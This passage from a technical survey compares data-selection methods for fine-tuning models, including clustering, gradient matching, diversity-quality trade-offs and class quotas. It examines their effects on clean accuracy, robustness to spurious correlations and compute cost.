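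Other methods shift the budget towards clusters that seem more useful. *GRIP* (2026) moves it from clusters the model has already learned to those it still handles badly. *CLIVO* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns the quotas for a particular target. It trains a separate copy of the model on each of 100 clusters, then averages the copies' parameters using trial quotas as weights. The averaged model approximates one trained on that mixture, so *CLIVO* can adjust the quotas by gradient descent without training a new model each time.

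This method selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 8 million to train a model that handles images and text. The learned quotas, with random selection inside each cluster, averaged 69.2 over four targets. Random selection from the whole pool averaged 67.0, and COINCIDE, an older method that sets cluster quotas by a fixed rule, averaged 66.7. Clustering by itself therefore gave no advantage here, and the gain came from learning the quotas.

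The learned quotas were also far from even. For general visual understanding, 73% of the budget went to a single cluster. Measured by entropy, the budget was spread over the equivalent of only 3 to 10 of the 100 clusters, depending on the target. Concentration evidently helps when the developer knows the target and tests on it. Wang and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, so their results don't show how such an uneven subset would affect performance on perturbed inputs.

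### TAGCOS: clustering gradients

*TAGCOS* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) was an influential early attempt to combine clusters with gradients. It computes a gradient for each example much as LESS does, but without a target set. It then tries to select a subset whose combined gradient matches that of the whole pool, because similar gradients throughout training should produce a similar model.

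K-means sorts the gradients into 100 clusters, and each cluster gets a quota proportional to its size. Within a cluster, TAGCOS looks for examples z and weights w_z that make

‖ Σ w_z g_z − μ ‖

as small as possible, where g_z is the gradient of example z and μ is the cluster's average gradient. (A small extra term discourages large weights.) It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method. At each step, this adds the example whose gradient lines up best with the part of μ not yet matched, then refits the weights of all the examples chosen so far. It stops when the quota is full or the error is small enough.

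Suppose a cluster has three examples with gradients (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean μ is (4/3, 1/3). Matching pursuit first picks one copy of (2, 0) and gives it a weight of 2/3, which leaves (0, 1/3) unmatched. The second copy has a dot product of zero with this remainder, so matching pursuit picks (0, 1) next. This is how TAGCOS, unlike LESS, avoids selecting duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for clustering first. The number of examples that matching pursuit needs is at most the size of the best possible subset, multiplied by a logarithmic term and divided by

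γ = λ / (λ + M G²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on weights, M is the budget and G is the length of the longest gradient. Inside a cluster, M shrinks to that cluster's quota, so γ is larger and the limit is lower. The argument compares upper limits, which may be far from the actual numbers. It also assumes that the best subsets of the separate clusters add up to roughly the best subset of the pool.

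Zhang and colleagues selected 5% of about 1.07 million examples from 17 instruction datasets and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. They tested the models on TydiQA (questions about passages in 11 languages), MMLU and BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks).

| Selection method | TydiQA | MMLU | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 52.1 | 46.9 | 41.4 | 46.8 |
| Gradient clusters, examples nearest the centre | 38.8 | 48.7 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
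| Matching pursuit without clusters | 53.6 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 46.8 |
| TAGCOS | 52.8 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Whole pool | 51.4 | 53.0 | 44.4 | 49.6 |

TAGCOS had the best average score of the 5% subsets, though not the best score on every test. Neither clustering alone nor matching pursuit alone beat random selection on average. Choosing the examples nearest each cluster's centre did especially badly on TydiQA, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the subset being dominated by English. A subset can therefore include examples from every cluster and still miss important variety within them.

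The choice of embeddings also affected the results. With embeddings from BERT, an older text model, the same procedure averaged 46.9, about the same as random selection. The reported average with Llama embeddings is 46.1, but the three scores listed average 47.4, so one of the published figures must be wrong.

TAGCOS's advantage also depends on the number of clusters. TAGCOS averaged 46.5 with 20 clusters, slightly below random selection, and 48.4 with 100. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) also clusters examples by their approximate gradients, but reports that the number of clusters made little difference on a programming benchmark.

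The subset chosen with Llama-2-7B also beat a random one on newer models, by 1.9 points on Mistral-7B and about one point on Llama-3-8B. This matters because selection took 231 hours on four processors, nearly as long as three training runs on the whole pool, so a developer saves time only by using the subset for several runs.

Zhang and colleagues did not test perturbed inputs, and TAGCOS has no mechanism specifically for them. It is designed to approximate the average gradient of the pool, so a kind of example that is rare in the pool has little effect on that average.

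### Adding quality to diversity

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, made an early case that diverse data improves robustness, although their main method, QDIT, does not use k-means. It measures the diversity of a subset A of the pool V with the facility location function,

d(A) = Σ max sim(a, v),

where the sum runs over every example v in the pool, and the maximum is over the examples a in the subset. The similarity, sim, is the cosine between the embeddings of two instructions. The total is high when every example in the pool has a close counterpart in the subset.

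QDIT builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × (increase in d) + α × q,

where q is a quality score from another model and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much quality counts.

In the ten-example pool, suppose similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. If α is 0, QDIT first picks an example from the largest cluster, which raises d by 6. It then picks one from the middle cluster, which raises d by 3, and then the rare example, which raises d by 1. These three picks include one example from each cluster, although QDIT never forms clusters.

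Quality can change the last choice, because a second example from the largest cluster might have a higher quality score than the rare one, even though it would add nothing to d. With α at 0.7, a common setting in the experiments, QDIT drops the rare example if its quality score is more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, below the other example's. The rule can therefore reject an example that is rare only because it is bad data, which equal quotas can't do.

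Bukharin and colleagues used "robust" to mean performing well on the instructions where a model does worst. They measured this in two ways. First, a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) scored every response, and they averaged the lowest 10% of scores for each tuned model. Second, they took the 10% of prompts with the lowest reward scores and had Claude 2 compare the responses with those of a reference model. The instructions contained no added typos or attacks, so neither measure shows whether the tuned model withstands such perturbations.

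LLaMA-7B was tuned on 10,000 examples selected from UltraChat, a pool of 1.3 million conversations. The average reward on the worst 10% of responses was 2.62 with random selection, 3.41 with selection by quality alone and 3.50 with QDIT. Diversity therefore accounts for only about a tenth of QDIT's gain over random selection, and quality for the rest. The quality scores came from a reward model, apparently the same one that judged the responses, which may exaggerate the benefit of selecting for quality.

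Across five pools, QDIT raised the worst-case reward by an average of 5.2% and the mean reward by 1.5% compared with selection by quality alone. The results were less consistent when Claude 2 made the comparisons. Selection by quality alone did worse than random selection on the hardest prompts in two of the five pools, which suggests that it had discarded useful variety. But QDIT did slightly worse than random selection in one of those two pools, and slightly worse than selection by quality alone in another.

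Bukharin and colleagues also tested the standard clustering method, dividing the data into 100 k-means clusters and selecting an equal number of the best examples from each. Its average performance was slightly below QDIT's, but its worst-case performance was often much lower. They suggest that some clusters consist mostly of poor examples, which still have to be selected to fill the equal quotas.

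Later work still selects for both usefulness and variety but measures them differently. *OnceSelect* uses a small model's uncertainty in place of quality and looks for variety within each cluster. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* estimates how much each example helps a model with a set of test questions, and uses clustering to keep those questions varied. Removing the clustering worsened the results, but the tuned models still beat those trained on the full pool.

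### Covering rare concepts

*Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) works with images and covers concepts instead of clusters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number often corresponds to a recognisable pattern, such as a beak or a hand. An image can contain many concepts, whereas k-means would put it in just one cluster.

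If x_i[c] is the strength of concept c in image i, the selector tries to maximise

F(S) = Σ log(1 + Σ x_i[c]),

where the outer sum runs over the concepts and the inner one over the images in the subset S. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. If each image shows a concept at strength 1, the first image adds log 2, or about 0.69, and the tenth adds only 0.10, so the selector moves on to concepts that it has barely covered.

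The selector also gives each image some credit for the concepts in similar images nearby, so it favours rare concepts that recur rather than isolated oddities. With a 10% budget on NABirds, a set of bird species photographs, the full method reached 42.9% accuracy, compared with 37.9% without the neighbour credit and 35.6% for random selection. Choosing images purely for the rarity of their concepts gave 33.1%, below random selection.

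The robustness test uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model can score well using only the background. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A model that relies on the background has low worst-group accuracy because it fails on waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

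| Subset (10% of Waterbirds) | Birds on the "wrong" background | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four replacement backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Random, with the same group sizes as *Mind the Tail* | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| *Mind the Tail* | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

The best competing selector reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.0%, 7.6 points lower, and training on the full dataset gave 80.1%. The last column shows the results of a direct perturbation test, in which a model had to classify the same bird correctly on each of four new backgrounds.

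Most of the benefit comes from the mix of groups. Random selection with the same group sizes accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points gained in worst-group accuracy, and for 26.6 of the 28.9 gained with replaced backgrounds. A developer who has background labels could get much of the benefit by balancing the groups directly, but the selector finds the unusual combinations without such labels.

The 7.6-point margin also depends on the number of neighbours and the type of network. The method normally uses each image's three nearest neighbours. With 1, 2 or 20 neighbours, worst-group accuracy was about 63%, only 2 points above the best competitor, while with 10 it was 71.5%. When Zhang and colleagues trained a different type of network on the same subsets, the margin was 3.1 points.

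The learned concepts helped much more on some tasks than on others. Replacing them with ordinary dense embeddings in both parts of the method gave 68.0% on Waterbirds at the 10% budget, almost the same as with concepts. On NABirds, the same replacement reduced accuracy from 42.9% to 34.9%. Telling similar species apart depends on small details, which the sparse concepts may separate more clearly.

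### Does coverage guard against unseen perturbations?

Coverage might help because a perturbed input may resemble an unusual example in the pool, and a subset that covers the pool is more likely to include something similar. Suppose every example in the pool lies within distance r of a selected one, and a perturbed input lies within distance δ of some example in the pool. By the triangle inequality, the perturbed input is at most r + δ from a selected example. If the model does well on selected examples and its loss rises slowly with distance from them, it should also do reasonably well on the perturbed input.

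Better coverage reduces r but does not change δ. For example, if the pool contains nothing resembling a request encoded in Base64, no subset of the pool will either. The model might still handle the request, but for reasons other than coverage.

The distance measure also has to reflect what makes the perturbation difficult. Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples covers ten topics equally, 20 of the examples, spread evenly over the topics, contain typos, and the budget is 50. If the clusters follow topic, equal quotas will yield one example with typos on average, the same as random selection. If the examples with typos instead form an eleventh cluster, equal quotas will yield four or five. Embeddings that capture meaning well may be the wrong choice, because they tend to place a sentence with typos close to its clean version. For jailbreaks, the clusters would probably need to separate types of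 attack as well as topics.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, give reason to doubt that ordinary embeddings separate examples that follow a misleading pattern in the data from those that break it, as a waterbird on land does. They tested whether an example's distance from its nearest k-means centre shows that it breaks the pattern. The distance was somewhat informative on Waterbirds and much more so on a very simple set of coloured digits, but it was close to random on three more realistic datasets, including one of online comments. Fine-tuning the embeddings on each dataset did not change this.

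Equal quotas might still select some of these examples, because distance from a centre is different from cluster membership. But the result suggests that Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for methods that rely on embeddings. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that subsets with less of the misleading pattern did not reliably produce more robust models.

Rare clusters may also consist of errors. If the single rare example in the ten-example pool has a wrong answer, selecting one example per cluster guarantees that a third of the training data is wrong. Random selection would include that example only three times in ten, so on average a tenth of the training data would be wrong. QDIT's quality score and the neighbour credit in *Mind the Tail* both reduce this risk, but they can also exclude a rare example that is correct and useful.

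When a perturbation corresponds to something rare in the pool, coverage can help a great deal. In NABirds, 160 of the 23,929 training images prominently show a human hand. A random 10% subset contained 20 of these images, from 20 bird categories, while the subset from *Mind the Tail* contained 60, from 50 categories. Accuracy on test images with hands rose from 28.6% with the random subset to 51.4% with the *Mind the Tail* subset.

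The benefit was much smaller for broader changes that were not used in the selection. Zhang and colleagues also selected images from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and tested the resulting models on artistic renditions and other unfamiliar images. At a 30% budget, their subset beat a random one by 1.7 points on renditions, 0.8 on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and 0.5 on synthetic images. It also beat the random subset by 1.0 point on ordinary test photographs, so much of the improvement may come from a better model overall rather than from added robustness.

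There is less evidence from language models. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025) clustered training examples by their sentence embeddings, then used reinforcement learning to choose which whole clusters to keep. One of its four datasets was ANLI, for which people trying to fool a model wrote questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With 5% of the training data, the best of seven learned selectors reached 57.6% accuracy and random selection reached 54.2%, while the full dataset gave 64.8%. Simply taking the 5% of examples with the highest loss gave 57.4%.

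ANLI's training questions are also adversarial, so even this did not test robustness to an unseen perturbation. Jha and colleagues found that the choice of clusters affected their reward, a small model's validation loss, less on ANLI than on the other datasets. Apparently, the sentence embeddings grouped questions by features that had little to do with what made them hard.

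## Does ordinary data selection beat random choice, and does it cost robustness?

Researchers designed most selectors to raise clean accuracy, but a random subset of the same size takes almost no computation to choose and is often hard to beat, as the results for first-order influence showed. A selector that beats random choice on clean questions may still leave the model less robust, because the examples that help most with typical questions can also teach shortcuts that fail on unusual ones.

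### Small budgets and a known target

Two selectors often differ in both their representation (the vectors that stand for the examples) and their selection algorithm (the rule that uses similarities between vectors to choose a subset). If one performs better, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) varied the representation and the algorithm separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*.

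They compared three representations. LESS uses gradients. RDS+ averages the model's internal states as it reads an example, giving later words more weight. EMBED uses a small ready-made text encoder.

They also compared five selection algorithms. The original rule in LESS ranks each candidate by its highest similarity to any part of the target set. Greedy round-robin instead cycles through the target examples, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each, until the budget is full. If the target set had one misspelled question and one paraphrased question, the LESS rule could fill the budget with candidates similar to only one of them, while round-robin would alternate between the two.

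| Candidate | Similarity to misspelled question | Similarity to paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If only two examples can be chosen, the LESS rule picks a and b, which both help mainly with the misspelled question. Round-robin picks a for the misspelled question and c for the paraphrased one.

The other three algorithms are based on optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points. They spread a fixed amount of weight from the target examples over nearby candidates, then keep the candidates that receive the most weight.

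Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000. The five target tasks included school mathematics, programming and questions in several languages, and each had only 8 to 81 target examples. They tuned Llama-2-7B three times for each combination.

When round-robin selected the examples, gradients gave the lowest loss on the target set for every task and the best test scores on three of the five. RDS+ was best on school mathematics, and random subsets were competitive on programming at larger budgets. When gradients represented the examples, round-robin tended to do best at small budgets and optimal-transport methods at larger ones. The original LESS selection rule did consistently worse than the alternatives, probably because it chose examples close to only some of the target questions. This rule, rather than the gradients, may therefore explain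 some of the disappointing results for LESS.

The advantage over random choice shrank as the budget grew. This is partly unavoidable, because a larger budget includes weaker matches. A budget of 500 examples covers the top 0.25% of the pool, while a budget of 10,000 covers the top 5%. If the budget covered the whole pool, every method, including random choice, would select the same examples.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain over random choice. The limit's main budget-dependent term shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the budget and d is the number of dimensions in the vectors. With the 8,192 dimensions that LESS uses, this term falls by less than 0.04% as the budget grows from 500 to 10,000. The theorem can therefore explain the shrinking advantage only if the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, which the paper suggests is possible.

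The ranking of methods also depended on the pool. With examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat gradient-based selection on three of the five tasks, and no selection algorithm was consistently best. Qwen3-4B did better on one difficult knowledge test without tuning than after tuning on any subset from the original pool.

A low loss on the target set did not guarantee a high test score. When Nayak and colleagues trained on 500 examples from the 10% of the pool closest to the target, EMBED's examples gave better test scores than LESS's on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. A developer who uses a perturbed target set should measure accuracy on perturbed questions rather than rely on the loss.

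### Random choice from very large pools

Developers often want a generally capable model and have no single target task. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selectors in this setting. They chose 10,000 examples from each of two pools: OpenHermes, which has over a million examples, and WildChat, which has about 440,000 English conversations. They also drew five random subsets of the same size from each pool.

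IFD, one of the six, is the Instruction-Following Difficulty score described earlier. SelectIT asks the model to rate each example and factors in how certain the model is. Cross-entropy picks the examples with the highest loss. DiverseEvol adds examples far from those it has already chosen. ZIP selects text with little repetition, measured by how poorly the text compresses. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

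| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random subsets (range) | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
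| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

On these pools, the selectors were more likely to hurt than help. Only 5 of the 24 selected subsets beat the best of the five random ones, while 10 did worse than the worst. Chance alone would produce about four of each, because a sixth random subset would have a one-in-six chance of beating the other five and the same chance of doing worse than all of them.

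Xia, Yu and colleagues also ran a significance test and found no selector significantly better than random. This adds little because the test pooled scores from benchmarks with very different typical values and could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. The range of scores across random subsets is more informative. It exceeds two points on OpenHermes for both models, which confirms that one random baseline is not enough.

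The result for LESS is compatible with the findings of Nayak and colleagues, because Xia, Yu and colleagues used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target set. With that target, LESS effectively searches for examples typical of the pool, which a random subset already supplies.

Xia, Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the highest-scoring examples within k-means clusters instead of across the whole pool. This raised the average score of cross-entropy selection on OpenHermes by about 3 points with Qwen2 and 5 with Llama3. It helped most of the other selectors less, and all eight clustered combinations still scored below the average random subset. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality at this scale, and that random choice does well because it preserves the pool's variety.

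A much simpler rule, favouring longer examples within each cluster, did better than most of the selectors. It beat every random subset on both pools with Llama3, but with Qwen2 it did about as well as random choice on OpenHermes and slightly worse on WildChat.

Selection can still help when the pool is large. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, RDS+ beat a balanced form of random selection at every size tested. With 326,000 examples, or about 6% of the pool, it scored 50.8, compared with 50.9 for training on the full pool. With more than a million examples, it did better than the full pool. But random selection beat all but two of the selectors in that study, so the success of RDS+ is weak evidence that selectors in general beat random choice.

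### Counting the cost of selection

A selector can beat a random subset of equal size and still waste computation. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) therefore set a limit K on the total:

cost of training on S + Σ cost of scoring x ≤ K,

where the sum runs over every example x in the pool. The selector has to score even the examples it rejects, so scoring can easily cost more than training.

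A training step computes the loss on an example and then its gradient, which takes about twice as much computation as the loss. Scoring an example by its gradient requires the same work, so scoring every example once takes about as much computation as training on the whole pool once. LESS uses gradients from four checkpoints, so a developer could instead train on the full pool about four times with the same computation. Training on the selected 5% for four epochs takes only a fifth of the computation of one pass over the pool.

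Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they fixed the number of training examples, LESS did best. When they fixed the total computation, selectors that needed less computation did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These included BM25, a search formula that scores examples by the words they share with the target set, and a selector that used a small text encoder.

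In Yin and Rush's experiments, using gradients to select data was worthwhile only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. They estimate from curves fitted to their results that the trained model should be about 10 times as large as the selecting model for gradients to be worthwhile, and about 5 times as large for a method based on perplexity. These ratios are rough because they are based mainly on three sizes of Llama 2.

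Using a very small model to select the data could meet the first condition easily. Nayak and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-7B using gradients from two versions of the 135-million-parameter SmolLM. The resulting subsets matched or beat random ones on all five tasks, and sometimes beat those chosen with Llama-2-7B's own gradients. Subsets chosen with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, were no better than random ones on several tasks, so not every small model is suitable for selecting data.

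A developer can also spread the compute for LESS over several models, because the pool's gradients are reusable. In Yin and Rush's tests, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives when this compute was shared among 10 tasks, each with its own tuned model, and beat them at 20. Robustness may not benefit in the same way, because a developer who puts typos, paraphrases and jailbreaks in one target set computes the gradients once but gets only one model from them.

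Other selectors also require a lot of computation. Xia, Yu and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight A100 processors to choose a single subset with DiverseEvol. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, the extra computation for RDS+ was worthwhile only when it selected at least 326,000 examples. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recommends simple rules or random sampling when the budget is limited.

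### Spurious correlations in the selected subset

All of these comparisons used clean tests. Another theorem from Nayak and colleagues suggests why good results on them need not extend to perturbed inputs. In simplified form, it states that

test loss ≤ distance from subset to target set + distance from target set to test set + other terms.

The selector can reduce the first distance but not the second. If the target set is clean and the test inputs are perturbed, the second distance includes the whole effect of the perturbation. The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than language models use, so the inequality is only a guide. The inequality also doesn't show whether selection makes robustness worse than random choice would. The best evidence on that comes from studies of spurious correlations.

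A spurious correlation is a link between some feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as the link between water and waterbirds in Waterbirds. In a text dataset that asks whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" may appear mostly in contradictions, so a model can score well by looking for those words. A model that relies on such a feature will make mistakes when a perturbation changes the feature but not the right answer.

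Dharmasiri and colleagues measured how selection changes these correlations in ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. Their "bias level" is the largest value of

P(a | y) / P(a)

over all classes y and spurious features a. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each appear on their usual background. Half of all the pictures then show water, so the bias level is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If backgrounds had nothing to do with the type of bird, it would be 1.

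They tested five scores. Two measure how far an example's embedding lies from a centre, one using the centre of a cluster and the other the centre of the example's class. The other three come from training a model on the full dataset. EL2N measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the right answer, another measures the model's uncertainty, and the last counts how often the model learns an example and then forgets it. For each score, they selected the hardest examples, the easiest, those in the middle, or a mixture of difficulties.

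Selecting by embedding distance barely changed the bias level. In Urbancars-C, a set of car pictures in which nearby objects are correlated with the type of car, the bias level was between 1.92 and 1.93 for subsets of 10%, compared with 1.92 for a random subset. Selecting by EL2N had a larger effect, with a bias level of 1.54 for the hardest examples and 2.0 for the easiest, the maximum for two classes of equal size. The spurious feature often helps the model get easy examples right, so choosing them tends to remove the counterexamples.

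The effect on robustness varied between datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy for six of the ten datasets after training on 40% of each. For the last column, Dharmasiri and colleagues chose the subset at random but used group labels to make the groups as equal in size as the data allowed.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest (EL2N) | Easiest (EL2N) | Random, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
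| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| Urbancars-C | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.6% |
| MetaShift (images) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

Training on the hardest examples beat training on a random subset on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Training on the easiest examples lost to the random subset on nine. Choosing easy examples therefore clearly risks lowering robustness, while choosing hard ones helps on many image datasets.

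The two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, are the closest to instruction tuning. On both, training on the hardest examples did about 14 points worse than training on a random subset. Even balancing the groups lowered worst-group accuracy, by 5.4 points on CivilComments and 2.9 on MultiNLI. Neither result suggests that a developer can make a language model robust just by reducing bias in its training data.

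Selecting the hardest examples improved robustness only when the subset contained more than about 10% of the data in Waterbirds and Urbancars, and more than 40% in MetaShift and CivilComments. The 5% budgets common in instruction tuning fall below both thresholds, although a large instruction pool may behave differently from these datasets.

To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and Urbancars-C with equal numbers of examples from each group and varied only their difficulty. Taking the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than taking random ones, so the hardest examples can reduce worst-group accuracy even when the groups are balanced. Some of them are probably mislabelled or too unusual to learn from. When the subset was very small, leaving out the hardest 3% before selecting often restored much of the lost robustness,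 even though it raised the bias level.

Average accuracy can hide these effects. At very small sizes, training on the easiest examples usually gave higher average accuracy than training on the hardest ones, but worst-group accuracy stayed well below that of random selection. As random subsets shrank, average accuracy on Waterbirds also stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially, which fits the low worst-group accuracy of the random 10% subset in *Mind the Tail*. Training on a small subset can therefore reduce robustness even when the examples are chosen at random.

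### Ambiguous examples

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) had already suggested avoiding both the easiest and the hardest examples. It recorded the probability a model gave to each example's correct label after every training epoch. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation (*Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, 2023).

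Suppose the probabilities over five epochs are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3. The confidence is 0.5 and the variability about 0.29, so the example is ambiguous. An example that stays near 0.95 is easy to learn, and one that stays near 0.1 is hard to learn.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that ambiguous examples contributed most to out-of-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training set. Easy examples helped training succeed, and hard ones often had wrong labels. A later study, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022), similarly found that subsets with many ambiguous examples and few hard ones generally did very well out of distribution, while easy examples gave nearly perfect accuracy on familiar data.

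This fits the benefit of leaving out the hardest 3%. Both results suggest that difficulty is useful up to the point where examples become errors or oddities. The evidence comes from classification, where each example has one correct label. An instruction can have many good responses, so a low probability for the one in the pool doesn't necessarily mean that the model finds the task hard. Computing variability also requires training on the examples to be sorted, which uses up much of the compute that a smaller subset saves.

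### Losing whole classes

Selecting by variability can also badly hurt accuracy on the hardest classes. In *DRoP*, an early systematic study of how selection affects these classes in image datasets, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested several selectors, including Dynamic Uncertainty. It keeps examples for which the probability of the right label varies most during training, much like the ambiguous examples in *Dataset Cartography*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it arguably gave the best average accuracy with one type of network. But when it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely. The model already tended to do poorly on those classes, so losing them lowered the average only slightly.

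Vysogorets and colleagues proposed setting a quota for each class and choosing at random within it. If r_k is the accuracy on class k of a model trained on all the data, the share of that class to keep is

d_k = d (1 − r_k) / Z,

where d is the overall share to keep and Z is the average error rate. With two classes of equal size, accuracies of 90% and 70%, and half the data to keep, Z is 0.2. The method then keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If a quota comes out above 100%, the method keeps the whole class and shares the remainder among the others.

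They justify the quotas with a simple model in which each class is a bell curve on a line and the classifier is a single cut-off point. One class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, the cut-off with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If the training data have twice as many examples of the wide class, the best cut-off misclassifies 9.1% of each. The worst-class error falls by 3 points, but the average error on balanced data rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

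In the same model, discarding the examples closest to each class's centre also removes more of the narrow class. But the remaining examples no longer follow the original bell curves, and the best cut-off hardly moves. This may explain why picking hard examples one by one gave less robust classifiers than random choice with suitable quotas.

On CIFAR-100, keeping half the data in this way raised worst-class accuracy to 45.4%, from 35.8% when training on all the data, but lowered average accuracy by slightly less than 6 points. Giving difficult classes more weight while training on the full dataset raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Setting quotas for groups instead of classes also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but a developer needs to know the groups to do this. Instruction pools rarely have group labels, so the nearest equivalent is to set quotas for clusters,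 as *GRIP* does.

### Effects on later training and unfamiliar tests

Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) study language models directly in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Developers often tune a model in several stages, so the subset chosen for one stage affects the model that the next stage starts from. In their main experiment, they tuned a model with about 8 billion parameters on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety in turn, keeping 25% of the data at each stage.

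The loss selector kept examples with the highest loss. The gradient selector kept examples whose gradients were large or similar to the current batch's. It used no target set, so it was closer to choosing hard examples than to LESS. Another selector chose examples spread across the embedding space. A quality selector used scores from a source such as a reward model. A combined selector balanced an example's immediate usefulness against its similarity to earlier choices.

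| Selector | Score on current stage | Forgetting (lower is better) | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Loss | 61.9 | 8.6 | 48.1 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 9.4 | 46.5 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 7.5 | 50.2 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| LHAS (the proposed correction) | 61.4 | 3.9 | 58.2 |

Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best earlier score on previous stages. The gradient selector gained 4.2 points over random choice on the current stage but lost 7.5 points out of distribution. It also slowed learning at the next stage. These problems persisted with larger budgets and were worst when consecutive stages had little in common, such as mathematics followed by code or safety.

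Yang, Zeng and Yang attribute the losses to concentration, measured as the share of variation in the selected gradients that lies along a single direction. That share was 0.63 for the gradient selector and 0.31 for random choice. Two subsets can improve the current task equally but affect the model's other abilities differently, and a concentrated subset is more likely to leave out what the next task needs.

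The correction, Long-Horizon Aware Selection (LHAS), scores each candidate x as

s(x) = u(x) + λc(x) + ηp(x) − ρa(x).

Here u is the score from the combined selector, and c rewards examples unlike those chosen in earlier stages. p measures agreement with a small set of examples representing future tasks, and the term a penalises repeated choices from the same cluster or gradient direction. The constants λ, η and ρ weight the terms.

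These results need replication before anyone relies on the exact figures. Yang, Zeng and Yang do not name the model, list only candidate datasets, and describe the out-of-distribution score only as an average over shifted or held-out tests. A lower score on such tests does not necessarily mean that the model is less robust to typos or attacks.

LHAS also had an advantage over the other selectors, because its examples of future tasks may have resembled the later tests. The diversity selector didn't have this advantage, so comparing it with random choice is fairer. It scored 1.7 points higher than random choice out of distribution, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8 over three runs.

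## Does selecting for known weaknesses make an instruction-tuned model more robust?

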